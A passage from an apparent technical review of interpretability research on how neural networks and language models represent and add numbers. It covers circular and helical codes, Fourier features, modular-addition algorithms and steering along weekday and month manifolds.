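The researchers also applied persistent homology to the 3,481 pairs of inputs modulo 59. A disc has no holes, unlike a circle or a torus. In 100 networks of each design and depth, the first layer mostly formed a disc in both kinds of transformer and in the networks that add embeddings. It formed a torus in the networks that join embeddings. Later layers formed discs or circles. Some final scores also appeared to form discs, but every one the researchers checked by hand was a ring with a hole too small for the method to detect.

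He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, describe how neurons can get from such a disc to the answer without attention. In their networks, which added modulo 23, a neuron with input phase φ had output weights close to cos(wc + 2φ). The phases of the neurons at each frequency were evenly spaced around the circle. Their theory uses neurons that square their input. The midpoint formula gives the squared input as

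2 cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [1 + cos(w(a + b) + 2φ)].

Multiplying this by the output weight and averaging over all phases leaves

cos²(w(a − b)/2) cos w(a + b − c).

This is the Pizza score with a square in place of the absolute value. No single neuron computes it, because each neuron also produces terms that depend on its own phase, and these cancel only across the group. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, adding up the three frequencies gives the correct answer, 1, the highest score, 1.25. The result is imperfect because 3 and 6 now score 0.375 instead of −0.5, since they equal 5 + 5 and 3 + 3 modulo 7.

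There is strong evidence that both kinds of transformer have the disc in their first feedforward layer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also conclude that both kinds use the same algorithm, which is harder to reconcile with one of the earlier results. A score computed from a disc should be weaker for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, but Zhong and colleagues found that the accuracy of their network with ordinary attention did not depend on a − b, even with a single circle.

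The removal experiments by Nanda and colleagues are valid under either algorithm, because they show that the network uses cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b) after the feedforward neurons, and both algorithms produce these terms. It is still unclear how much of the multiplication happens in attention and how much in the neurons.

### Addition as a set of remainders

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe the same computation in terms of remainders. If the modulus is 66 and a neuron has frequency 11, its response repeats every 6 numbers, so it depends only on the remainder after division by 6. A neuron that is active for one or two remainders narrows down the answer, and neurons at other frequencies narrow it down further.

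A prime modulus such as 67 has no factors except 1 and itself, so no frequency gives exact remainders. But at frequency 11, the numbers 0, 6, 12 and 18 lie close together, each 1/67 of a turn from the next. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. A neuron responds to the whole set, and sets from several frequencies overlap at the right answer. The researchers call this algorithm the approximate Chinese remainder theorem, after the theorem that a number's remainders can identify it. When they trained networks with modulus 66, the networks tended to learn frequencies that give exact remainders. Grid-cell modules combine their spacings in a way similar to the approximate algorithm.

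This account is compatible with the trigonometric one and explains why a few frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues prove a bound for frequencies chosen at random and weighted equally. For modulus 113, six frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every wrong one by more than a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus ten times as large, eight frequencies are enough for the same guarantee. In their trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew with the logarithm of the modulus.

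### What pushes training towards few frequencies

A single frequency can be enough in principle. Huang and Li (2025) proved in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* that a network of two neurons can do modular addition exactly if its neurons compute sines. So correctness alone does not determine how many frequencies a network uses.

Margin maximization gives a good explanation of why each neuron settles on one frequency. A network's margin is the gap between the scores of the right answer and the best wrong one, measured on the pair of input numbers where this gap is smallest. With very light weight decay, the network that minimizes the training objective is the one with the largest margin for a given total size of the weights. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that if a network has one hidden layer of neurons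 that square their input, and the layer is wide enough, every neuron has a single frequency when the margin is as large as possible. Networks whose neurons mix many frequencies can also fit all the data, but their margins are smaller.

He et al. explain how training leads each neuron to be dominated by a single frequency. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies. The one with the best combination of initial strength and phase alignment grows much faster than the others and eventually dominates.

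Neither result explains why a whole network would use only a few frequencies. The proof by Morwani and colleagues requires the network to use every frequency at least once. He and colleagues trained networks whose 512 neurons covered all 11 frequencies, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that neurons in a similar network were spread almost evenly over the frequencies.

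The number of frequencies a network learns depends on its design. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learned all the frequencies, whereas adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a handful. They did not know why. Even then, the concentration is only partial. In two networks that *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compares, the five strongest frequencies held about 75% of the embedding's strength.

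Weight decay seems a likely cause of sparsity, because the network that Nanda and colleagues studied became sparser as weight decay removed its memorized answers. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found the opposite effect later in training. He trained two-layer transformers to add modulo 53 and isolated the part of their activity needed for the task. When the networks grokked, this part had about 15 dimensions. With continued weight decay, it grew to about 50, and the number of frequencies approached the maximum of 26. When he switched weight decay off after grokking, the number stayed small.

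The growth comes from weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights. If one frequency with strength 1 provides the whole margin, the penalty is 1, whereas four equally useful frequencies with strength 1/4 provide the same margin for a total penalty of 4 × (1/4)², or 1/4. Weight decay therefore favours spreading the margin over many frequencies, provided that each has its own directions in the network. The advantage shrinks when frequencies share directions.

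It is unclear why the network that Nanda and colleagues trained still had only five frequencies after 40,000 passes with weight decay. The results fit an account in which a few frequencies outcompete the others early in training and are enough to answer every pair correctly, after which the network may or may not add more. This account is inferred from several different designs, and nobody has tested it in all of them.

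### How far the results extend to language models

Training a transformer only on correct answers to modular addition can produce a circular code that the network depends on. The circle follows the structure of the task rather than the usual order of the numbers. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to multiply modulo 113. Its embedding seemed to use nearly all frequencies when the numbers were in their usual order, but had only a few when they were reordered as successive powers of a single number. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat. Multiplying two numbers means adding their positions in this sequence, so multiplication becomes addition modulo 6. The network trained modulo 113 likewise multiplied by adding angles.

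The algorithm also appears in a small image generator that Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*. Pictures of letters stood for the numbers from 0 to 22. Given two pictures, the network learned to draw the letter for their sum modulo 23, and it combined periodic codes using the same trigonometric identities. The researchers leave open whether this extends beyond modular addition.

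These findings may not apply to language models. The small networks use all their capacity for one task and train on a large share of its possible inputs, while a language model learns about numbers from text, along with everything else. Nanda and colleagues note that larger models use more circuits to solve harder tasks, and that their own analysis took a great deal of manual work on one network. Even for modular addition, the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained behaved differently when the attention or the width changed.

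The methods may apply more widely than the algorithm does. Schiffman used the same technique for isolating the necessary activity on six language models, including versions of GPT-2 and Llama. In each model, the activity needed to choose between singular and plural verbs lay along a single line rather than a circle, and reversing the activity along that line reversed the model's choice. Researchers can test whether a language model adds numbers with circles by looking for periodic components and then removing or changing them. Finding circles there would be more surprising than finding them in the small networks, because most sums in ordinary text do not wrap around.

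## Numbers in language models

Pretrained language models represent the size of numbers roughly as positions along a line from small to large. They also give numbers a periodic code that repeats every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, although the line alone could be enough to add ordinary numbers.

### Waves along the number line

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model with a single token for each whole number from 0 to 520. They put the embeddings of these tokens in numerical order and took one coordinate at a time, which gives a list of 521 values x(n). A Fourier transform compares this list with waves of different periods. For period T, it calculates

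Σₙ x(n) cos(2πn/T) and Σₙ x(n) sin(2πn/T).

Suppose a coordinate is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. For T = 2, every term in the first sum is 1, so the sum is as large as it can be. For T = 10, the terms almost cancel. Zhou and colleagues combined the results for all the coordinates into one strength for each period, and the strengths spiked at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Because 10 is a whole multiple of all four periods, these waves depend only on a number's last digit. Other pretrained models had similar spikes.

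To see whether the model uses these waves, Zhou and colleagues trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260. It then reached 99.7% accuracy. They converted each layer's output into scores for the possible answers. For 15 plus 93, some layers raised the scores of all even numbers or all numbers ending in 8, and others raised the scores of numbers close to 108.

The table shows a simplified calculation of how such waves combine. Each answer c gets the score cos(2π(c − 108)/T) for each of four periods T, and its total is the sum of the four scores, weighted equally.

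| Answer c | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 107 and 109 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 103 and 113 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 98 and 118 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The slow wave barely separates 108 from its neighbours. The fast waves separate those numbers clearly but cannot separate 108 from 98 or 118, so the most likely wrong answers are off by 10. When GPT-J, another language model, added numbers incorrectly, 93% of its errors were multiples of 10, as were all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's. This fits the account but is weak evidence for it, because a mistake in carrying would also produce an error of 10.

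The better evidence comes from removing waves from the outputs of the model's attention layers or feedforward networks. The table shows the model's accuracy after each removal. Fast waves are those with periods of about 10 or less.

| Waves removed | From attention | From feedforward networks | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without slow waves in the feedforward networks, the model's answers tended to be off by 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still right. Without fast waves in attention, the answers were off by less than 6. The feedforward networks therefore mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention mainly determines its last digit.

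The periodic code comes from pretraining on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on addition alone, it developed no spikes, reached only 94.4% accuracy and was often off by one. A smaller version, GPT-2-small, reached 54% when trained from scratch but 100% when it started with fixed number embeddings from a pretrained model. This experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the waves and how much from everything else in the embeddings.

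### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a single shape for the linear and periodic parts. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In their description, the residual stream at the token for a number a is a weighted combination of nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

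A line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Each step from one number to the next moves the point along the line and 360/T degrees around the circle, where T is the circle's period. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the combination of one line and four circles, each with a different period, a generalized helix.

The researchers tested this description with activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a model into another. The model first processed a sum a + b, then a sum with a different number in place of a. During the second run, the researchers replaced the new number's vector with the original vector for a, or with an approximation of it, and measured how much the score of the answer to a + b rose.

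| What they copied into GPT-J | Largest rise in the answer's score |
|---|---|
| The whole vector | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine main directions of variation | 6.13 |
| A polynomial in a | 3.09 |

The helix therefore contains most of the information about the number *a* that GPT-J uses for addition, mostly in its circles. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the result is not just due to the flexibility of the fit. But the nine main directions of variation did better than the helix on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, so the helix leaves out some of what the model represents about numbers.

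Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, as small transformers do when they learn modular addition. For 15 + 93, the angles on the circle of period 10 are 180 and 108 degrees, which add up to 288, the angle for 8. The circle of period 100 also gives 8. The numbers 8 and 108 have the same angles on these circles but different positions on the line.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The feedforward networks in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and later layers convert it into an answer. Adding two helices gives the correct position along the line, but the rotation that adds their angles requires multiplication, which Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. The helix for a + b accounted for less of the computation in Llama than in the other two models.

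In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same three models at the equals sign, just before the answer. For each quantity in a calculation, they asked whether a probe can read it, what shape it forms, whether the shape belongs to that quantity or comes from a related one, and whether changing the shape changes the answer. In all 338 comparisons that strongly favoured one shape, that shape was either a helix of changing radius or a torus built from two periods. These results refine the helix account without contradicting it.

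Ownership was much rarer. Only 46 of 1,330 combinations of model, layer, quantity and other settings passed all four tests, and 81% of the shapes came from related quantities. The count of 46 is probably too low, because some quantities can hardly pass. The last digit of a product, for example, depends entirely on the product of the two last digits, so its shape normally counts as inherited. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about saying which quantity a helix represents.

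The waves also matter more in some models than in others. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) found 22 directions that control the answers of Gemma4-12B-it, which writes numbers one digit at a time. The 11 directions most closely aligned with Fourier components had only 23% of the full effect on its answers, compared with 84% in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Spikes without readable digits

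*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same spikes in every system it examined, including transformers, recurrent language models such as Mamba, and two older methods that learn one fixed vector for each word (GloVe and FastText). The spikes even appeared in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text. People presumably write round numbers more often than others, which would give such a list a period of 10.

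A list of frequencies does not let anyone read off a number's last digit, however. To test which systems make the digit available, Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the remainder of each number from 0 to 999 after division by T. They measured success with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (accuracy − 1/T)/(1 − 1/T),

expressed as a percentage, so 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. They compared three networks of roughly 300 million parameters, all trained on the same 10 billion tokens of text. For T = 10, the transformer scored 85, which means that the probe got about 87% of the last digits right. Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent network, scored 78. The LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, was at chance, even though its spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

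Fu and colleagues prove that a number's remainder after division by T is readable from its embedding only if the embeddings have Fourier power at period T or its harmonics, the shorter periods that fit a whole number of times into T. When T is 10, the remainder is the last digit. A wave of period 10 has the same value at 3, 13, 23 and so on, as does each of its harmonics, so the Fourier transform at these periods depends only on the average embedding for each last digit. If the power at all these periods is zero, the ten averages are identical, and the best probe of the kind they trained gives every digit the same probability. They also prove that power at these periods is not sufficient for a readable remainder, because it does not depend on how widely the individual embeddings are scattered around the averages.

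Their example uses an embedding with only one coordinate. Write a number as n = 10m + r, where r is its last digit, and let

e(n) = Ar + Bm.

For the numbers from 0 to 999, m runs from 0 to 99, so the average embedding for digit r is Ar + 49.5B. The second term is the same for all ten digits, so changing B does not affect the strength at period 10, but it can make the digits unreadable. The table shows this for A = 5 and two values of B.

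| Number | Last digit r | e(n) if B = 0.03 | e(n) if B = 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.03 | 31 |
| 7 | 7 | 35 | 35 |
| 11 | 1 | 5.03 | 36 |
| 8 | 8 | 40 | 40 |
| 12 | 2 | 10.03 | 41 |

When B is 0.03, the numbers ending in r lie between 5r and 5r + 2.97. Each last digit therefore has its own cluster, and a linear probe can identify all ten digits. When B is 31, numbers with different last digits alternate along the line (last column). A linear probe can divide the line into at most ten intervals and assign one digit to each, so its accuracy falls to about 11%.

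Something similar happened in the LSTM. Numbers with the same last digit were scattered much more widely in some directions than in others, which hid the periodic signal. The largest variance was 8,569 times the smallest. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, as in a transformer, this ratio fell to 1,048, and κ rose from chance to 39 for the last digit and 85 for odd versus even.

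A spike in a model's embeddings is therefore not enough to show that the model has a usable code for the last digit. The earlier conclusions about GPT-2-XL still hold, because removing the waves changed its answers and a probe reads the last digit from its embeddings with a κ of 99. Fu and colleagues obtained nearly perfect scores for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 in eight pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. Scores for remainders modulo 7 were close to chance in all of them except the largest, DeepSeek-V3, where κ was 84.

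### What makes the remainder readable

To find out which features of text produce a readable code, Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on altered versions of the data.

| Change to the training data | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| Each number can interact with at most seven others | 77 |
| Context limited to 64 tokens | 72 |
| Each number can interact with at most one other | 53 |
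| Numbers cannot interact with one another | 45 |
| Context limited to 2 tokens | 41 |
| Runs of numbers from other documents replace the originals | 29 |
| Random draws with the same overall frequencies replace all numbers | Chance |

The spikes were nearly the same in every version, so how often each number occurs is enough to produce them. Whether a digit is readable also depends on information about which words and numbers occur together. Some of this information comes from the words around a number, since digits were still partly readable when numbers could not interact. Some comes from the order of the numbers, which is the only such information left when numbers from other documents replace the originals.

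The transformer trained on the original text later learned to add six-digit and nine-digit numbers faster than the one trained on text with randomly replaced numbers. The replacement also removes everything else a model could learn about numbers from the text, so this result doesn't show that the readable digits caused the faster learning.

The optimizer, the rule that adjusts the weights to reduce errors, had a smaller effect that depended on the architecture. Using Muon instead of the more common AdamW raised κ from 72 to 85 in the transformer and from 70 to 78 in Gated DeltaNet, but lowered it from 80 to 77 in Mamba-2.

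When Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition, the result depended on how the tokenizer divided numbers into tokens. Their tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits. To add 1,600 and 2,700, a network must produce 300 as the last group and carry 1, which is addition modulo 1,000. Networks trained on numbers of up to nine digits developed clear spikes and nearly perfect codes for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 with either optimizer. When every number and sum fitted into one token, there was nothing to carry between tokens. The spikes then varied with the optimizer and the random starting weights, and the codes for remainders stayed near chance. This may be why GPT-2-XL developed no spikes when Zhou and colleagues trained it from scratch, since their sums also fitted into single tokens.

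The base of the number system also affects whether networks develop readable remainders. Networks that learned addition in base 15 developed them modulo 3, 5 and 15, but those that learned it in base 16 developed none. Fu and colleagues suggest that addition in base 10 or 15 splits into two smaller modular problems, one for each prime factor, while base 16 can't be split this way because its only prime factor is 2. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because small transformers learn periodic codes for prime moduli such as 113, which can't be split either.

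### Months and weekdays as ordinary sums

Finding the month six months after August is addition modulo 12. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does not find the answer by moving around a circle, even though language models place the months on one.

They first located where the model combines its two inputs, the starting month and the number of months to add. Using a method that searches for directions in the residual stream, they looked for places where copying activity from one question to another would change only one of these inputs. This worked for each input more than 90% of the time at the last token, just before the feedforward network of layer 18. Just after that network, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and the answer itself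 could be changed instead. The same layer combined the inputs in questions about weekdays, hours and plain addition.

Feucht and colleagues next copied activity from 6 + 8 into a question about months, and Llama tended to answer February. Copying in the opposite direction, from a question about six months after August into a plain sum, tended to produce 14 or sometimes 114. More than 60% of copies in this direction gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and none made the model answer with a month. The extra 100 makes sense if the sum lies on circles whose periods all divide 100, because 14 and 114 are then at the same point on every circle.

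These transfers are strong evidence against addition on a circle of months. Two questions whose answer is March can have sums of 3 and 15, which would be the same point on a 12-month circle, but the two sums produced different numbers after copying. Feucht and colleagues also looked for a circle of answers at the last token and could not reliably find one until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had formed the sum.

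Llama's mistakes also suggest that it computes an ordinary sum and then converts it to a month or weekday. If it instead added by moving around a circle, passing from December to January should be no harder than any other step. Llama answered 100% of the months questions correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when it was larger. For weekdays, accuracy fell from 95% to 65%. Even when Llama gave the wrong month, copying its activity into a plain addition problem revealed the correct total in 63% of cases, so many of the errors arose when it converted the total back to a month.

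Feucht and colleagues then trained probes on plain sums to read the sine and cosine of a + b at periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and used the probes to steer the model. In the question about four months after March, the sum is 7, so setting the angles on the circles to those for 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, steering moved the model's answers towards the chosen target for months, weekdays and hours, although the probes had never been trained on those questions. But they had to make the circles ten times larger to get this effect, and steering hardly changed the answers to some questions.

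Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18's feedforward network, do most of this addition. Switching them off reduced accuracy from 95% to 24% on plain sums and from 81% to 37% on month questions that involve adding at most 12 months. With only these neurons active in that network, accuracy was 86% on the sums and 78% on the month questions. The neurons fall into groups with different periods, and each group adds to the circle with the same period.

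These neurons may perform part of the rotation that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Each neuron in Llama's feedforward networks multiplies two values computed from its input. In questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons computed one value mainly from the starting hour and the other mainly from the number of hours to add. The trigonometric formulas for adding angles use such products. In plain addition, however, both values in every neuron depended on both numbers, so the exact method is still unclear.

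The evidence is weaker for weekdays than for months. In the copying experiments, Llama seemed to number Monday as 5, but steering worked best when Saturday was 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues could not explain the mismatch. Still, the same neurons matter for weekdays, since switching them off reduced accuracy on weekdays from 92% to 41%.

In a follow-up study, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama to make its base-10 circles for the starting month and the number of months more regular. Although they never trained it on the answers, its accuracy on a wider range of months questions rose from 36% to 73%, compared with 72% after ordinary training on correct answers. When they copied only the improved circles into the original model, accuracy rose only to 37%. They recovered most of the improvement by copying activity along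 the 16 directions in which the two models differed most. Training the circles must therefore also have changed other activity that the model needs to answer correctly.

Llama's circle of months is partly separate from its calculations with months. The model represents the months as a circle at the token for a month, but it can do the arithmetic with a code it also uses for ordinary numbers. That code is built from circles too, with periods that come from the decimal system rather than the calendar. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, so other models, or questions about the number of months between two dates, might work differently. They did not determine how Llama converts 14 to February, and the circle of months could play a part in that step.

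## Days and months in language models

Engels and colleagues found circular representations of weekdays and months while questioning the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form, this hypothesis holds that a language model represents each concept along a single direction in its activation space, and that every activation is a sum of a few such directions. Distance along a direction can represent how strongly a concept is present, but it is a single number, so it can't represent position in a cycle without a jump where the cycle restarts.

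### Features that need two dimensions

A circle has two coordinates, so it might be nothing more than two ordinary features side by side. Engels and colleagues therefore define when a feature really needs several dimensions. A feature, in their definition, assigns a point in d dimensions to every input on which it is active. It is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits its coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

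- The groups are statistically independent. Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The points are a mixture of two separate sets, and b is zero throughout one of them. Dog breeds would fit this if each breed had its own axis and only one was active at a time.

Points spread evenly around a circle meet neither condition. If the cosine is 0.62, the sine must be 0.78 or −0.78, so the coordinates are not independent, and rotating the axes doesn't change that. A straight line crosses a circle at most twice, so it cannot contain a large share of the points on the circle.

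Real data rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close the data come. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow straight band. For GPT-2's weekdays, the separability index was 0.95 bits and the mixture index was 47.5%, which made the weekdays a better candidate for an irreducible feature than most alternatives.

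Clustering raises the mixture index, because a band through two of seven tight, equally common clusters holds 29% of the points. By the strict definition, seven exact points would count as reducible, because a line passes through any two of them. The definition therefore suits a continuous circle better than a ring of separate days.

### Circles from sparse autoencoders

Many researchers think that language models use superposition, which means they store more features than they have dimensions by representing features as overlapping directions. Engels and colleagues extend this idea to features that each occupy a small subspace, with different subspaces nearly at right angles. They looked for these features using sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations by adding up vectors from a large learned dictionary. A penalty makes the autoencoder use only a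 few vectors at a time, and researchers hope that each vector will correspond to one concept.

Two dictionary vectors could cover the plane of a circle, but most points would need both to be active. The autoencoder's sparsity penalty favours a larger set of vectors that point to different parts of the circle, with only some active at once. When Engels and colleagues trained autoencoders on an artificial circle, the vectors spread out around it. Neighbouring vectors in such a set point in similar directions, so the researchers grouped the dictionary by similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting shapes.

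In GPT-2-small, they sorted about 25,000 vectors from layer 7 into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly half by eye. Three groups, representing weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, formed circles. Ranking all 1,000 groups by the two indices placed these three 9th, 15th and 28th, so the choice did not depend only on visual judgment. The largest direction of variation usually corresponded to how strongly the feature was active, which makes the full shape closer to a cone.

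In Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 of 2,700 groups and again found weekdays and months, but no other clear cases. Such features may be rare, or the search may miss them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to suspect the search. Autoencoders often break a curve into overlapping patches, each with its own vector, much as neurons with different preferred angles divide up a ring. Vectors that belong together therefore can't always be identified by their similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked for vectors that tend to be active together or to exclude one another, and recovered both known and new curves.

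### Replacing the day

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" The table shows how many answers each model got right.

| Model | Weekdays (49 questions) | Months (144 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would give about 7 and 12, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the arithmetic. In the two larger models, the researchers changed the activation at the token for the starting day or month:

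1. They trained a linear probe to read the cosine and sine of the day's angle from the five main directions of variation.
2. They replaced these two values with the values for another day.
3. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions, so that nothing else in it could identify the original day.

They then measured how far the model's scores moved from the original answer towards the answer for the new day. In early layers, this change worked almost as well as copying in the whole activation from a question about the new day, and usually better than copying only the five main directions. The effect disappeared after layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token.

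The autoencoder's circle also worked, although nobody had fitted its plane to these questions. In layer 8 of Mistral, it changed the difference in scores by 2.01, compared with 2.58 for a probe trained on the questions. The plane transferred better between layers. When the researchers used the layer-8 plane and probe in layer 6, the plane still changed the difference by 2.32, while the probe had almost no effect.

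Engels and colleagues also placed Mistral's activation at points at 100 angles around the circle's center and at distances from zero to twice its radius. They concluded from the model's answers that the angle encodes the day.

These experiments are strong evidence that later layers can identify the day from the angle alone. They are weaker evidence that later layers rely on the angle in an ordinary run, because step 3 removes any other code for the day that the model might normally use. They also do not show that the model adds by moving around the circle. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answers such questions with ordinary base-10 addition. The two results are compatible if the circle encodes the starting month and later layers convert that month into a number.

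Engels and colleagues found a circle of answers at Mistral's final token. They first subtracted everything in the layer-25 activations that depended on the starting day alone or the number of days alone, which accounted for 82% of the variance. The circle accounted for another 9 percentage points. They suggested that the model might have produced the circle with an algorithm like the Clock or the Pizza. But layer 25 is late enough that the circle could represent the finished answer, as it seems to in Llama.

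### Moving along the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, worked with finished answers. They recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the final token in layer 28 of 32, averaged them over all questions with the same correct answer, and drew a smooth curve called a spline through the averages. They drew a second curve through the model's average output probabilities, which covered the seven days and one extra category for all other tokens. To measure the distance between two sets of probabilities p and q, they used

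d(p, q) = √(½ Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²).

Both curves formed loops in calendar order. When the model answered Monday, for example, Sunday and Tuesday were more likely than Thursday. The table shows the correlations between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve.

| Questions | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
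| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |

The researchers decided in advance to group the activations by the correct answer before averaging them, and to fit a smooth, closed curve that passes exactly through every average. They did not impose the calendar order, which came from each average's angle in the plane of the two main directions of variation. They had no data between days, so the spline alone determines the curve's shape there.

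The correlation of 0.99 is less impressive than it looks. Seven averages form only 21 pairs, so Wurgaft and colleagues added four points from the curve between each pair, or 84 in all. The correlation therefore mostly compares two fitted curves. Any two smooth loops through seven evenly spaced points in the same order would match closely, regardless of what the arcs represented.

Steering gives better evidence because it tests how the model responds to points between the days. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activation with 50 successive points on the way from one day to another and averaged the outputs over 16 questions. The researchers set each position of the activation directly, whereas the bump in the laser experiments on flies slid or jumped by itself. Along the curve from Monday to Friday, probability shifted smoothly through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Along a straight line,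 it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the midpoint other tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day. Many of the researchers work at Goodfire, whose own account, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, gives an example in which the straight line from Monday to Friday leads to predictions that are not days.

The jumps are surprising if the days lie on a flat circle. Suppose each day's score is the similarity between the activation and that day's average. On such a circle, days one, two and three steps apart have similarities of 0.62, −0.22 and −0.90. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, Tuesday and Wednesday should therefore score highest, at (0.62 − 0.22)/2 = 0.20 each, compared with (1 − 0.90)/2 = 0.05 each for Monday and Thursday.

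If the loop bends through more dimensions, as it does for narrowly tuned neurons, the similarities could be 0.3, 0 and 0 for days one, two and three apart. At the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday, those two days then score 0.5, while Tuesday and Wednesday score 0.15, so the answer jumps straight from Monday to Thursday. The weekday correlation between straight-line distances and distances around the circle also suggests a bent loop, because it is 0.89, and a flat circle would give about 0.98.

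Wurgaft and colleagues compared the two paths by measuring how far each output p was from the nearest point q on the output curve. They used the distance −log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero for a perfect match. For weekdays, the distances totaled 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. For months, they totaled 0.36 and 1.09.

Part of this gap may come from the steering method. Steering along the curve changed only 64 components of the activation and kept the rest from the original question, whereas steering along the straight line replaced the whole activation. Steering along the line therefore also erased information about the question, which could have made unrelated tokens more likely.

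Wurgaft and colleagues then reversed the test. They started with a straight path and adjusted it until the model's outputs followed the output curve, without using the activation curve as a target. The adjusted path moved towards the activation curve. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.77 for weekdays and 0.75 for months, compared with 0.42 and 0.32 for straight lines. This is stronger evidence than the correlations that the bend in the activations is linked to the model's outputs, though only close to the output.

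### Between the days

Smooth changes near the output don't establish that the model has a continuous circle. When only a few layers remain, moving the activation from Monday's average towards Tuesday's can shift probability from Monday to Tuesday even if ordinary text never produces an activation between the two averages.

Engels and colleagues looked for text whose representation falls between those of neighbouring days or months. In layer 30 of Mistral, phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" moved the activation towards Monday, and "very late on Tuesday" moved it towards Wednesday. In the groups from the autoencoder, "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. These positions make sense, but there are too few of them to fill in the circle.

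Gupta and colleagues tested the arcs more thoroughly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They drew the same kind of spline through the weekdays but steered at the day's own token in layer 2, which left most of the network to process the change. The output now moved in steps, changing little near each day and quickly between days. A small shift along the ring affected later activity 3.7 times as much between days as at them. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. Steering Llama in layer 28 gave a smoother response. Both the stepped and the smoother responses also appeared with the questions Wurgaft and colleagues had used.

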